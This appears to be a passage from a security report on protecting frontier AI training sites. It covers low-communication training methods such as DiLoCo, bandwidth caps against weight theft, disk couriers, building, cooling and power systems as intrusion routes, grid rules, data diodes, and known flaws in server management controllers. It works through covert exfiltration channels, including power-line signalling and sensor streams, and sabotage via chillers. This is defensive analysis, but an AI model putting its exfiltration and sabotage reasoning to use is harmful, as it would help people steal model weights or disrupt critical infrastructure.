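Part of DiLoCo's apparent success comes from its outer optimizer. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo improves training even with a single group, when the work isn't split. Comparing multi-group DiLoCo with ordinary training therefore understates how much splitting the work raises the loss. For a model with 2.4 billion weights, DiLoCo with eight groups had 1.1% higher loss than ordinary training but about 1.5% higher loss than DiLoCo with one group.

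The method seems to harm larger models less, though the trend is less clear for the largest ones. With eight groups, the excess loss over ordinary training fell from 3.9% at 35 million weights to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. With four groups, the fitted curves imply that DiLoCo should overtake ordinary training at about 4 billion weights, but it was still slightly behind at 4 billion and a little further behind at 10 billion. The researchers did not tune these two largest models individually, which may explain why the results differ from the curves.

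A small increase in loss can be equivalent to a much larger percentage cut in computing. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, using about a fifth less computing raises loss by 1%. The 0.3% increase in loss with four groups is equivalent to using about 6% less computing.

#### Streaming, compressed and asynchronous versions

In the original method, all sites stop and exchange the whole model at once, so the link is idle most of the time and then briefly needs a lot of capacity. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had the sites exchange the model in pieces on a staggered schedule, keep training while a piece is in transit, and send each number in 4 bits. For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 250 billion tokens, this version matched the loss of ordinary training and sent 400 times less data.

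The changes depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to copy only the second change, training while the exchange is in transit, on models with 1.5 billion weights. With a delay of just five steps, training became unstable and failed within about 900 steps. The likely reason is that the attempt left out exchanging the model in pieces, which makes late updates tolerable.

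*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) also removed the need for sites to keep pace with each other. A central coordinator merges whatever pieces have arrived and doesn't wait for a slow or broken site. Each piece crosses the network every 24 steps. A model with 9 billion weights, trained with eight groups, averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. Sending 4 bits per number raised the loss by only 0.09%, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32%, so simple rounding probably can't shrink the data much further.

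The team also trained a 12-billion-weight model with eight groups spread across four parts of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did with all the groups in one data center. Ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 times slower, although the team concedes that a serious project would have reserved more bandwidth for it.

| Method | Source | Largest model compared for quality | Steps between exchanges | Reduction in traffic or link capacity | Quality compared with ordinary training |
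|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiLoCo | Douillard and colleagues, 2023 | 400 million weights | 500 | 500 times | Slightly better at 150 million weights |
| DiLoCo scaling study | Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 30 | Over 100 times | 0.2% lower loss with two groups, 0.3% higher with four |
| Streaming DiLoCo | Douillard and colleagues, 2025 | 4 billion | 100 | 400 times | Same loss at 1 billion weights |
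| Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo Team | 9 billion | 24 | About 240 times with 4-bit numbers | Similar test scores |

A larger run in 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, over the internet. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team lists the method used for that run among related methods. Covenant-72B is still less than a twentieth the size of Llama 4 Behemoth.

It is also unclear how well these models respond to later training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most studies compare loss, and that performance after fine-tuning is underexplored. The version of DiLoCo it tested did worse than ordinary training. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team disputes that this is a general problem. After the same fine-tuning, its 5-billion-weight model scored higher than an ordinarily trained one on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against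 21.4). These mixed results don't suggest consistent damage, but they are weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger.

### The link after a hundredfold reduction

In the 2-trillion-weight example, ordinary training sends 4 TB in each direction every 10 seconds, an average of 3.2 Tbps. If the sites exchange weight changes every 100 steps, or about every 17 minutes, the average falls to 32 Gbps. Sending those changes as 4-bit numbers reduces it further, to 8 Gbps.

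The link would then be much easier to encrypt. Two 100 Gbps encryptors in series could protect each end, instead of 64. In Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt network, each link end would need twelve 400 Gbps encryptors instead of 1,200, even without compression, if traffic were spread evenly over time. However, that network has 23 sites, and model quality tends to fall as the number of sites grows.

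The savings are smaller if the sites stop training during each exchange. Charles and colleagues simulated training a 405-billion-weight model and estimated the link speed needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary training needed 324 Gbps, and DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges needed 34 Gbps. The total traffic falls a hundredfold, but the required speed falls only about tenfold because each whole exchange has to fit into a short pause.

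None of this reduces the bandwidth enough to stop a thief. Even 8 Gbps is 8,000 times the 1 Mbps cap under which stealing the example model takes a year. A thief who compressed the weights to 4 bits each could copy the model over the 8 Gbps link in 17 minutes, exactly the time between two exchanges. As with ordinary synchronization, a link just fast enough for the training can carry the whole model in one interval at the same precision, so the theft would take a year only if the sites synchronized once a year.

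Some versions also send the weights. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the coordinator collects pieces of each site's weights and sends back updated pieces, so anyone who could read the traffic would see the whole model within 24 steps. A site that rejoins after a long failure also copies the weights and optimizer data, together about three times the size of the model, from another site. A laboratory that capped the traffic on its links would have to deliver this copy on disk.

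### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to split up because much of the work is running the model. Some sites run the model on tasks and send records of its attempts, with their scores, to the site that holds the trainer. The trainer updates the weights and sends new copies back to the other sites.

Generating sites send back much less data than they receive. Suppose each update uses 10,000 attempts averaging 50,000 tokens, and recording each token's identity and the probability the model gave it takes 8 bytes. The records then total 4 GB, one-thousandth of the 4 TB that each generating site receives. These figures are illustrative, but the records grow with the amount of text generated, not with the number of weights.

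At 1 Mbps, a site would need about nine hours to send 4 GB, so a strict cap on a generating site could allow one or two such updates a day, but not one every few minutes. The site could send less by scoring the attempts locally and discarding those the trainer can't learn much from. The cap would not help the trainer, which must send a complete copy of the weights for every update. Under the SL5 draft, that copy would have to leave on disk.

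Every generating site also holds the full weights, so splitting the work this way gives a thief more places to steal them. The generating sites also need somewhere to run the programs the model writes, which makes them harder to lock down than sites where the model only answers questions in text.

If new weights arrive rarely, the generating sites make attempts with an old version of the model. These attempts are less useful for training because they show the mistakes of a model that has since changed. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that reinforcement learning needs fewer updates between chips than training on text does. It also quotes the researcher Ege Erdil, who warned in 2025 that "we don't know about this new paradigm of RL".

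This could matter more over time. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go in practice to reinforcement learning attempts and generating training data. If so, a lab might keep the tightly synchronized work on one campus and run the rest at other sites.

### A daily exchange on disk

Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging data daily on physical media, but only as a speculative example for reinforcement learning. Moving the data would be the easy part. In the 2-trillion-weight example, each site's changes take up 4 TB, or 1 TB at 4 bits per number, which fits on a single drive. The 72-trillion-weight model in Epoch AI's scenario would need 144 TB without compression, which a courier could still carry in a case.

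#### A day of drift

The harder problem is how far the models drift apart in a day. At 10 seconds per step, a day of training is 8,640 steps, and at the pace of Epoch AI's hypothetical run it is about 18,000. The longest interval between synchronizations in the 2023 experiments was 2,000 steps, on a model with 150 million weights, and Charles and colleagues tested none longer than 300. Most later work has not tested longer intervals. *AutoLoCo* (2026), which adjusts the interval during training and communicates 27% less than standard DiLoCo, leaves longer intervals to future research.

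A daily exchange looks less extreme as a share of the whole run. A 100-day run would have 100 exchanges, while the 2023 tests with 1,000-step and 2,000-step intervals had 64 and 32, respectively. A day between exchanges may be tolerable if the damage depends on the share of training that passes between them, but it is far outside the tested range if the damage depends on the number of steps. The published experiments don't show which matters more.

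Reinforcement learning may have an advantage here too, because a step can't finish until enough long attempts are done. If a step took 10 minutes, a day would contain only 144 steps, well within the range that works for training on text. The experiments above concern training on text, so they don't show whether the same range is safe for reinforcement learning.

Shipping disks also adds delay. A truck needs about 12 hours to cover the roughly 700 miles between Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites. If the chips trained for a day and then waited for the truck, they would sit idle a third of the time. If they kept training, they would have to merge changes that were about 4,300 steps old. Streaming DiLoCo tested delays of up to 20 steps and advised a limit of five. Two campuses an hour apart would lose only about 4% of their time by waiting, so disks suit a regional cluster much better than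 a national one.

#### Couriers and malware

A 100-day run would require 200 deliveries with two sites, or 4,400 with 23 sites if one is the hub. Each delivery gives an adversary a chance to steal, copy or swap a drive, and a daily schedule makes the route predictable. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption and physical safeguards for these transfers. A laboratory could also send the keys separately and have two people accompany every drive.

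Encryption therefore matters as much for disks as for fiber. The advantage of a disk is that a spy has to physically obtain it, whereas a tap on a cable can record for months. A disk that carries only changes to the weights is also less useful to a thief, who would need the starting weights as well. In reinforcement learning, the disks would carry full copies of the model, so a thief who obtained one disk and its key would have the model.

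Disks can also carry malware, and an attacker could alter a drive's firmware before the laboratory buys it. The laboratory could destroy each drive after one use and read incoming drives on an isolated machine that accepts only arrays of numbers in the expected format. These precautions would be cheap compared with the cluster, although the machine that reads the drives would be an obvious target.

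A slow exchange leaves time for inspection. Staff could test the merged model before either site adopted it, which might catch crude sabotage. They could also recompute a random sample of steps if training were exactly reproducible. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team built a system that logs a run's timing and failures so that engineers can replay it exactly, but its physical experiments used only on the order of a thousand chips.

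### Whether frontier developers would accept the risk

Li and colleagues report that Meta considers only lossless methods for reducing traffic between buildings, which is a reason to be less optimistic about rare synchronization. DiLoCo doesn't qualify because it changes how the model learns, even when the final loss is the same. If a run went wrong, researchers would have to work out whether the cause was the data, the model or the rare synchronization.

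Cost also favors a fast link. If the 6% penalty for four groups applied to the $150 billion of computers in Epoch AI's scenario, it would waste the equivalent of $9 billion, over 20 times the estimated cost of the fiber and switches. A company that can buy a fast link has little reason to accept even a small loss of quality. Meta can buy one, so its preference doesn't show that rare synchronization would fail. If security rules forbade a laboratory from using a fast link, it might have reason to accept that loss.

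Some companies might adopt the method anyway for its reliability. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. Such a company would probably choose short intervals between synchronizations, but it would learn how large models behave when parts of a cluster train alone.

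#### A test of day-long intervals

A developer could test day-long intervals without shipping anything. It could split one large cluster in half, let the halves exchange weight changes once a day, and delay each exchange by the time a courier would take. For comparison, a second run with the same model, data and amount of computing would synchronize at every step. The model should have at least several hundred billion weights. Starting both runs from the same partly trained checkpoint would reduce the cost, but they would need to continue for several weeks to show whether the damage accumulates.

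Researchers should start with cheaper experiments. A small model that takes a tenth of a second per step finishes 8,640 steps in about 15 minutes, so a run with 100 exchanges, one every 8,640 steps, would take only a day. By varying the interval and the length of the run separately, researchers could find out whether the penalty depends on the number of steps between exchanges or on the share of training those steps make up. Repeating this at 1, 10 and 100 billion weights would show whether the penalty shrinks as models grow. They would have to tune the outer optimizer each time, since Charles and colleagues found that its best update size rises with the interval.

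The large test should also include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because equal loss doesn't guarantee an equally useful model. If the daily version's loss came within about 0.3% of the ordinary version's, and the model did as well after later training, the gap would be equivalent to giving up roughly 6% of the computing. A laboratory that took theft by a state seriously might well accept that. A 2% gap would be equivalent to giving up about a third of the computing, and the laboratory would probably do better to train a smaller model on one campus.

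## Building, cooling and power systems as ways in

A laboratory that trained on one campus, or moved its weight changes by disk, would have no fast link between sites to guard, but other data connections would still run out of the building. Chillers, batteries, generators, fire alarms and door locks all contain computers, and the companies that maintain them often connect to them remotely. A saboteur can stop a training run just by shutting off the cooling. Stealing the weights is harder, because the thief has to get from the cooling controls to machines that hold the weights and then get the weights out.

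### What each system is connected to

A building management system collects readings from most of this equipment and sends settings back. One widely used product is Johnson Controls' Metasys. Security Arsenal's *CISA ICSA-26-225-14* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, describes Metasys as running heating and cooling, lighting, access control and links to fire-safety equipment in data centers and elsewhere. An intruder on a Metasys server might therefore be able to change both the temperature and the door permissions.

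The table gives a typical arrangement, though sites differ.

| System | Data going out | Commands coming in | Usual outside maintainer | Contact with the computing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chillers and liquid-cooling units | Temperatures, flow, leaks | Temperature and pump settings | Equipment maker or controls contractor | A leak or loss of flow may slow chips or shut down racks |
| Power distribution | Voltage, current, breaker positions | Opening and closing breakers | Switchgear maker | Power limits for racks |
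| Batteries | Charge, temperature, faults | Charging settings | Battery maker | Chips may adjust their power to the remaining charge |
| Generators | Fuel, output, faults | Start, stop, test | Generator maker | Usually none |
| Fire systems | Alarms, faults | Tests and resets | Alarm company | May cut power to a room |
| Doors and cameras | Entry records, video | Permissions, unlocking | Security contractor | May share staff accounts with office computers |
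| Utility meter and grid controls | Power use, fault records | Orders to cut power | Utility | An order may slow or stop jobs |

Of these systems, cooling is the most urgent for the chips. Microsoft puts about 140 kilowatts of equipment in each Fairwater rack and cools it with liquid from a facility-wide system. If a rack's share of that system held 50 liters of water (an invented figure) and the water kept circulating but stopped losing heat, it would warm by 20°C in about 30 seconds.

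Chips have their own temperature sensors and slow down or switch off when they overheat, so they don't depend on a message from the building for protection. But a warning from the building gives the software time to save a checkpoint, and the building can also report leaks that the chips' sensors wouldn't detect. Both messages need very little data. A leak detector could switch an electrical contact that a controller on the computing side reads as "leak" or "no leak". An intruder in the building management system could then raise a false alarm and stop the rack, but couldn't send it a program.

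### Why training ties power to computing

Large training runs make the power supply harder to separate from the computing. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), written at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains that the chips in a run alternate between computing together at close to full power and synchronizing at close to idle power. When tens of thousands of chips do this at the same time, a site's demand can swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts. Running finished models does not create similar patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

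The frequency of the power swings can be more dangerous than their size. In the training run that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation fell between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines have natural frequencies below 1 cycle per second, and neighboring generators can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5. A load that varies at one of these frequencies can build up a large oscillation, even if each variation is small. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation that ended only when operators took the plant out of service. The plant's disturbance was about 200 megawatts, and a large training run could exceed that.

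Microsoft and its partners have developed three remedies, which Choukse and colleagues compare:

- **Filler work.** Software gives the chips useless calculations whenever they go quiet. A prototype slowed training by less than 5%, but it also occupied many processor cores with reading the power data every millisecond.
- **Power floors in the chips.** NVIDIA's GB200 can keep its power above a set minimum and limit how quickly it rises or falls. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%.
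- **Batteries in the racks.** They charge while the chips are quiet and discharge while the chips are busy. They waste little energy but cost more to install.

Power floors alone won't satisfy a strict utility. The GB200 can briefly draw 110% of its rated power, so even the highest floor leaves a swing of 20%. A 100-megawatt job whose utility allowed swings of only 10 megawatts would need additional smoothing. Using the feature also wears out the hardware, and engineers disagree about how long it lasts. Choukse and colleagues expected a reasonable lifespan compared with a GPU's usual five years. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* estimates that the smoothing features in newer NVIDIA racks last one to two years, depending on use, and favors software.

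None of these remedies needs a live connection to the utility, because the utility can state its limits once and engineers can load them as settings. The important connections are between the building and the chips. A cloud provider can program the GB200's power settings out-of-band, over the management network that also reaches the small controllers inside the servers. Choukse and colleagues recommend that rack batteries and GPUs exchange information about the remaining charge. They also call for a backstop that monitors power across the whole data center for dangerous oscillations, slows the chips if it finds one, and disconnects circuits if slowing them fails.

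An intruder who controlled that backstop could halt training at will. They could also turn off the smoothing, which would send the power swings to the grid and might damage equipment far from the site. A laboratory should therefore treat the backstop as part of the isolated computing network, with its own current sensors, and give no outside contractor a login.

#### What the power line reveals

Power use reveals some of the same information as the timing of encrypted traffic. The utility's meter data would probably show when a run started and stopped and, if the meter were fast enough, how long each training step took. Thiergart and colleagues require dedicated power conditioning in the secure zones to prevent this kind of analysis. Smoothing the load, which helps the grid, would also hide some of this pattern.

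An intruder inside the computing network could also signal through the power line by making the chips work harder for a one and less for a zero. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes to send, but the 2-trillion-weight example model would take a million years.

### What grid operators want from a data center

Grid operators have become stricter because data centers sometimes disconnect from the grid all at once. Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes a fault on a Northern Virginia transmission line on July 22, 2026, after which many data centers switched to backup power. Demand fell by about 3,000 megawatts, and the frequency jumped across the eastern grid before control systems brought it back down.

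In July 2026, Texas's utility commission approved a rule requiring large computing sites to stay connected during grid disturbances. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, wrote the rule. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) specifies, for example, that a site must stay connected for two seconds if the voltage falls to between 80% and 90% of normal. After a deeper dip, the site must be drawing at least 90% of its earlier power within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The rule generally exempts sites that were running, or had firm agreements and funding in place, by November 14, 2025. A group of industrial customers disputed ERCOT's authority to impose the rule.

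Two seconds is too short for a person to act, but the site's own equipment can measure the voltage, so the site doesn't need to receive a message. If a site fails, its owner has 90 days from ERCOT's request to investigate and report the cause. Staff could review the records for that investigation and carry them out on a disk. ERCOT may also order a site that poses an imminent risk to disconnect until its owner has shown that it can comply.

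Under the rule, the cooling may shut down when the voltage falls below 35% of normal, but the computers must be back near full power within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Chillers can take minutes to restart, so the operator may need a reserve of cold water to cool the computers until then.

#### Orders to use less power

A second group of rules covers emergencies when the grid is short of power. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires utilities to have a way to cut power during forced outages to large customers that connect after 2025. Any equipment needed for this must be in place before the customer connects. When ERCOT has used up nearly all its other options, it can also require sites of 75 megawatts or more that own enough backup generation to switch to that generation or reduce their load.

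In July 2026, the utility commission applied the law to a planned 260-megawatt AI data center beside a wind farm. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, the site must be able to shed its whole load within 30 minutes, by physically opening a breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when practicable.

National rules are less settled. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued its highest level of alert in May 2026. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), urges grid companies to collect details of each large computing site, including battery settings, how fast its load can change, and how much of it is for AI training. It also recommends fault recorders at these sites and says grid operators should send instructions by "voice, SCADA, or other communication platforms". SCADA is the remote-control technology utilities use for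 their own equipment. These actions are not mandatory, and they apply to grid companies, not data centers. But Henry reports that NERC is due to file its first standards for computing loads by the end of 2026 and a plan for more by March 31, 2027.

Few of these requirements need a direct data connection to the computing network.

| Requirement | Time allowed | Connection the site needs |
|---|---|---|
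| Texas rule on deep voltage dips | 2 seconds after recovery | None, since local sensors detect the dip |
| Emergency order to the 260-megawatt site | 30 minutes | A telephone and a breaker |
| Faster response the same site may offer | 10 minutes | Staff on duty, or a separate controller |
| Voluntary Texas emergency service | At least 24 hours' notice | A telephone |
| Fault recorders recommended by NERC | Continuous | Outgoing data only |

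#### The case for flexible data centers

Companies have a commercial reason to accept such orders, because a site that can cut its power use may get a grid connection sooner. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the existing US power system could take on 76 gigawatts of new load if the new customers gave up an average of 0.25% of their maximum yearly use, equal to about 22 hours at full load. The estimate ignores transmission limits, so it is probably too high for many places where companies want to build.

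Most of the cuts would be partial, so they would spread over more than 22 hours. Norris and colleagues found that the new load could keep at least half its power in nearly 90% of the affected hours, and that an average event would last 1.7 hours. These figures imply at least 40 hours of cuts a year, in two dozen or more events.

Partial power cuts are harder for a training run to handle than for ordinary computing. The run can't drop half its chips without reorganizing the work, although engineers could lower the power limit on every chip and train more slowly. If they stopped the whole run for each cut, a 100-day run would lose at least 11 hours, plus the time to save checkpoints and restart. Few laboratories would connect the grid to their training software to avoid a delay of roughly half a percent.

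Some companies are automating how AI sites respond to peak demand. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes work with Emerald AI and others on sites that adjust their own power use while protecting priority jobs. This would be useful for a site that serves the public, but at a site holding secret weights it would connect the utility to the job scheduler through a chain of software, and the laboratory would have to defend every part of it.

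### Getting readings out and orders in

A data diode can carry the outgoing readings. In a common design, a transmitter on one side shines light into a receiver on the other, and no fiber runs back. Nuclear power plants in the US use one-way devices to send readings from protected systems to less protected networks. The sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so it has to repeat important messages. Nobody outside can ask for a missing reading.

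A diode pointing outward stops a saboteur outside from sending commands in, but it doesn't stop a thief from sending weights out with the temperature readings. Suppose 10,000 sensors each send a 32-bit reading every second, or 320 kbps in total. A thief who could use that whole stream would need about three years to send the example model's weights, or 72 days after compressing them to one bit each. If the sensors sent readings only once a minute, the compressed copy would take about 12 years.

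The laboratory can avoid that risk by keeping the building network separate from the computing network and attaching the diode only to the building side, so that the weights have no path to the diode. The utility's meter and fault recorders can sit where the power line enters the site, where they can measure everything the utility needs without any connection to the servers.

An incoming order can't travel backward through that diode, which leaves the laboratory with three options.

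1. **A return path.** A second diode can point inward. Two diodes in opposite directions make a two-way connection, so the inward one should accept only a few fixed messages, such as "reduce to 50%" or "resume". An intruder could abuse these to interrupt the run but would have difficulty sending anything else.
2. **A separate controller.** A device on the building network can receive the order and open breakers or switch to batteries and generators. It never communicates with the servers. If it cuts their power without warning, the run loses the work done since the last checkpoint.
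3. **A person.** The utility telephones a control room, and an operator inside the secure area saves a checkpoint and lowers the power. The operator has to check that the call is genuine, for instance by calling back on a known number.

For a training site in Texas, the third option looks best. Thirty minutes should be enough to verify an order and save the model, and the site can keep a breaker outside the secure area in case nobody responds. A controller is worth adding only if the company wants to offer the grid a faster response.

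### Break-ins and known flaws

In the best-known theft connected with a building contractor, in 2013, thieves used credentials stolen from a refrigeration company to enter the network of the US retailer Target and took about 40 million payment card numbers. The contractor's account was for billing and project management, not for controlling refrigeration. The thieves could reach the card data because Target's internal networks were poorly separated. An AI lab with the same weakness could lose its model weights after a break-in at any supplier.

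Other intruders took control of a building's systems but obtained no valuable data. Also in 2013, two researchers from the security company Cylance got administrator access over the internet to the building management system of a Google office in Sydney. They looked at floor plans and alarm controls and reported the problem, so the case doesn't show whether they could have reached Google's other systems. In 2021, attackers disabled about three-quarters of the devices in a German office building's automation system and locked the engineers out, so staff had to turn the lights on and off at the circuit breakers.

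None of these attacks was on an AI data center, but products used in data centers have security flaws too. In bulletin AV26–265, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) passed on advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA about WebCTRL, a building management system, and about Schneider Electric's Data Center Expert and power-monitoring software. Bulletin AV26–074 covered Metasys servers, and AV26–241 covered a Honeywell building controller. The bulletins list the affected products and versions so that operators can patch them, but they do not report break-ins. How much access an intruder would gain depends heavily on how each site has connected the product.

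Outside maintenance companies add a separate risk, because one company may hold logins for many sites. CERT@VDE (2026), a German security service for industrial equipment, lists a September 2026 fact sheet from the FBI and CISA on working safely with the firms that install and connect control systems. Thiergart and colleagues set much stricter rules for the secure zones, where any vendor without the highest clearance needs a continuous escort who has it, and the laboratory must log everything the vendor does. Vendors could not remotely maintain equipment on the SL5 Network, because it has no outside connections.

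#### What a saboteur needs

Sabotage requires much less access than theft. In August 2023, a voltage dip shut down chillers at a Microsoft data center in Sydney, and staff had to turn off servers as the rooms warmed. An intruder who controlled the chillers could shut them down on purpose, and keep doing so until caught. Each interruption would delay a training run by hours or days, though checkpoints would preserve most of the work.

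Pumps and chillers can have simple local controls that ignore impossible settings, which limits the damage an attacker can do. Staff can also practice running the plant by hand with its network disconnected. This would require more technicians on site, including at night, but their wages would be small for a campus that costs tens of billions of dollars.

Fire systems deserve particular care because they can help a thief even if they have no connection to the computers that hold the weights. Exit doors often unlock during an alarm, and people leave the building. A spy who triggered a false alarm might get a few minutes near the racks or the drives that store checkpoints. CISA (2026) published an advisory in August on Simplex Incident Manager, a Johnson Controls fire-safety product. Since the exits have to open for safety, guards would have to treat every alarm as a possible diversion and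 watch the doors from outside.

### Shared plants and private power

Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression between secure zones as an open question. It matters because large sites share these systems for efficiency. Microsoft says a single chiller plant cools its Atlanta GPUs, and the Fairwater sites serve several customers.

Whether halls can share a cooling plant probably depends on the threat. Two halls can share cold water without sharing data, so a shared plant is acceptable against theft as long as its controllers have no network path to the servers. This fits the draft's definitions, under which a system needs to be inside a secure zone only if it can reach protected information over a network. But a shared plant is also a common point of failure for every hall it serves, so a laboratory worried about sabotage would want separate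 pumps and controllers for each hall, and enough spare cooling to keep running if one set fails.

A site could also try to avoid the grid's demands by generating all its own power. Utility Dive quotes ERCOT as saying that truly islanded sites would generally fall outside its connection process, though they might still have to register with the state. Such a site would have no utility meter and receive no orders to cut its load.

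But a training site disconnected from the grid would need its own power plant and control system. Turbine makers often monitor their machines remotely, and a gas supplier has meters and valves on the pipeline. The laboratory could refuse remote access and employ the turbine engineers itself, but that would bring more people and machinery inside its defenses. The power swings would also be harder to absorb, because a few local generators would have to handle them instead of a whole grid. NVIDIA notes that power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. The site would therefore depend even more on batteries and the controls that link them to the chips.

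Keeping the grid connection and adding full backup power avoids some of these problems. When an order arrives, a separate controller can gradually move the site onto its own supply, and the chips keep training without receiving any message. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, thinks the July order effectively requires full backup for Texas data centers built beside a power plant, though he called this an "untested assumption". In Atlanta, Microsoft instead relies on a dependable local grid and has no on-site generators or battery backup for the GPUs. This saves money and construction time, but training there would have to stop if the grid failed or the utility ordered a full cut.

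## Management controllers inside the servers

An intruder with access to the cooling controls can stop a server, but an intruder with access to its baseboard management controller (BMC) can also change the software it runs. The BMC is a small computer on the server's main board, with its own operating system and network address. Through it, an operator can switch the server on or off, use its screen and keyboard remotely, read its temperatures, and replace its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. The operator can also attach a virtual disk, a file on the network that the server treats as a plugged-in drive.

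A BMC has to work when everything else on the server has failed, so its designers gave it unusually deep access. *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the specification for IPMI, an older standard for controlling BMCs, as allowing "full access to system memory and I/O space". An intruder with that access might read anything in the server's main memory, including parts of a checkpoint.

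### A firmware update on 10,000 servers

Large operators can't do without BMCs because they have too many servers to visit. If a technician needed 15 minutes to update the firmware on one server by hand, 10,000 servers would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. With BMCs, one operator can do the job from a console:

1. The operator downloads the new firmware from the manufacturer, checks that the file is genuine, and tries it on a few servers.
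2. In the cluster's management software, the operator selects the 10,000 servers and divides them into batches. NVIDIA's product for this is Mission Control, which also handles power, leak detection and links to the building management system, according to NVIDIA (2025).
3. The software contacts each BMC over the out-of-band network and logs in.
4. Each BMC receives the file, checks the manufacturer's digital signature and writes the firmware to a memory chip on the board.
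5. The BMC restarts whatever the update affects and reports the new version. Technicians visit only the servers that fail.

On one Supermicro board, the BMC's firmware is at most 64 megabytes, so sending 10,000 copies at a total of 10 Gbps would take about nine minutes. Restarting the servers would take longer. If each server were out of service for half an hour and the operator updated 500 at a time, updating all 10,000 would take 10 hours.

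#### Counting the controllers

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar AI chips) probably has about 100,000 management controllers. Some servers have more than one. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) covers updates for both the BMC and a second controller, the HMC, on the company's DGX and HGX systems. Advanced network cards, switches, power shelves and cooling units can also have their own controllers.

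The estimate below assumes racks similar to NVIDIA's GB200 design, with 72 accelerators in 18 servers. The other quantities are rough assumptions.

| Equipment | Assumed number | Controllers in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Server BMCs | 18 per rack | 25,000 |
| Second controllers for the accelerators | 18 per rack | 25,000 |
| Network cards with their own controller | 18 per rack | 25,000 |
| Switches inside the racks | 9 per rack | 12,500 |
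| Power shelves | 8 per rack | 11,100 |
| Switches between racks | 5,000 in total | 5,000 |
| Cooling units | 1 per 8 racks | 170 |
| **Total** | | **about 104,000** |

A cluster with eight accelerators in each server might have half as many controllers. A controller in a power shelf can stop a rack but cannot access the weights, whereas a server's BMC may be able to access data in memory. All controllers need passwords and updates, though, and an operator who neglected 1% of them would leave about 1,000 easy targets.

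### Flaws in controller firmware

The NSA and CISA published joint guidance on protecting BMCs in June 2023, well before the current wave of AI construction. CISA (2023) wrote that operators often overlooked strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation, and NSA (2023) quoted its cybersecurity technical director, Neal Ziring, making much the same point.

Attackers have exploited a flaw in MegaRAC, firmware from American Megatrends (AMI) that many server makers use in their baseboard management controllers (BMCs). The security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in March 2025. It let an attacker take control of a MegaRAC controller without a password. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* lists its severity as 10.0, the highest possible score. On June 25, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities with evidence of active exploitation. Federal agencies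 had until July 16 to deal with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes this as the first BMC flaw in the catalog. It lists possible consequences, including permanent hardware damage and endless restarts that operators can't stop remotely. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasize the worst outcomes. The catalog entry shows that attacks took place, but not that anyone broke into an AI data center.

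#### One supplier, many brands

A flaw in shared firmware affects servers from manufacturers that may seem unrelated. Eclypsium names AMD, ARM, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers whose servers use MegaRAC firmware. A laboratory that bought from both Gigabyte and Supermicro so that one flaw wouldn't affect all its servers might still have had the same flaw in both.

Shared firmware also slows repairs. AMI has to write a fix, and each server maker has to adapt and test it for its own boards before the operator can install it. Some companies were still waiting for complete patches more than three months after the disclosure, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*.

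AI servers have the same problem. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws that NVIDIA's security researchers found in an AMI firmware package common in data centers. They wrote working attacks for nine of them. Once they controlled the BMC, they could also take over the server's operating system. AMI patched the flaws, and NVIDIA published its own notices in parallel so that its customers could act sooner.

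#### Findings since the AMI attacks

Some repairs have taken much longer. Supermicro's BMCs check a signature before accepting new firmware, but in January 2025 researchers found a way around the check. Supermicro fixed the flaw, but researchers at the security company Binarly bypassed that fix and the next one. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, judges the January 2026 patches effective, after more than a year and three rounds of repairs. The Hacker News (2025) lists the severity of the two flaws from the middle round as 6.6 and 6.4. These scores may understate the risk to a laboratory, because an attacker who has already got in could use such a flaw to stay for years.

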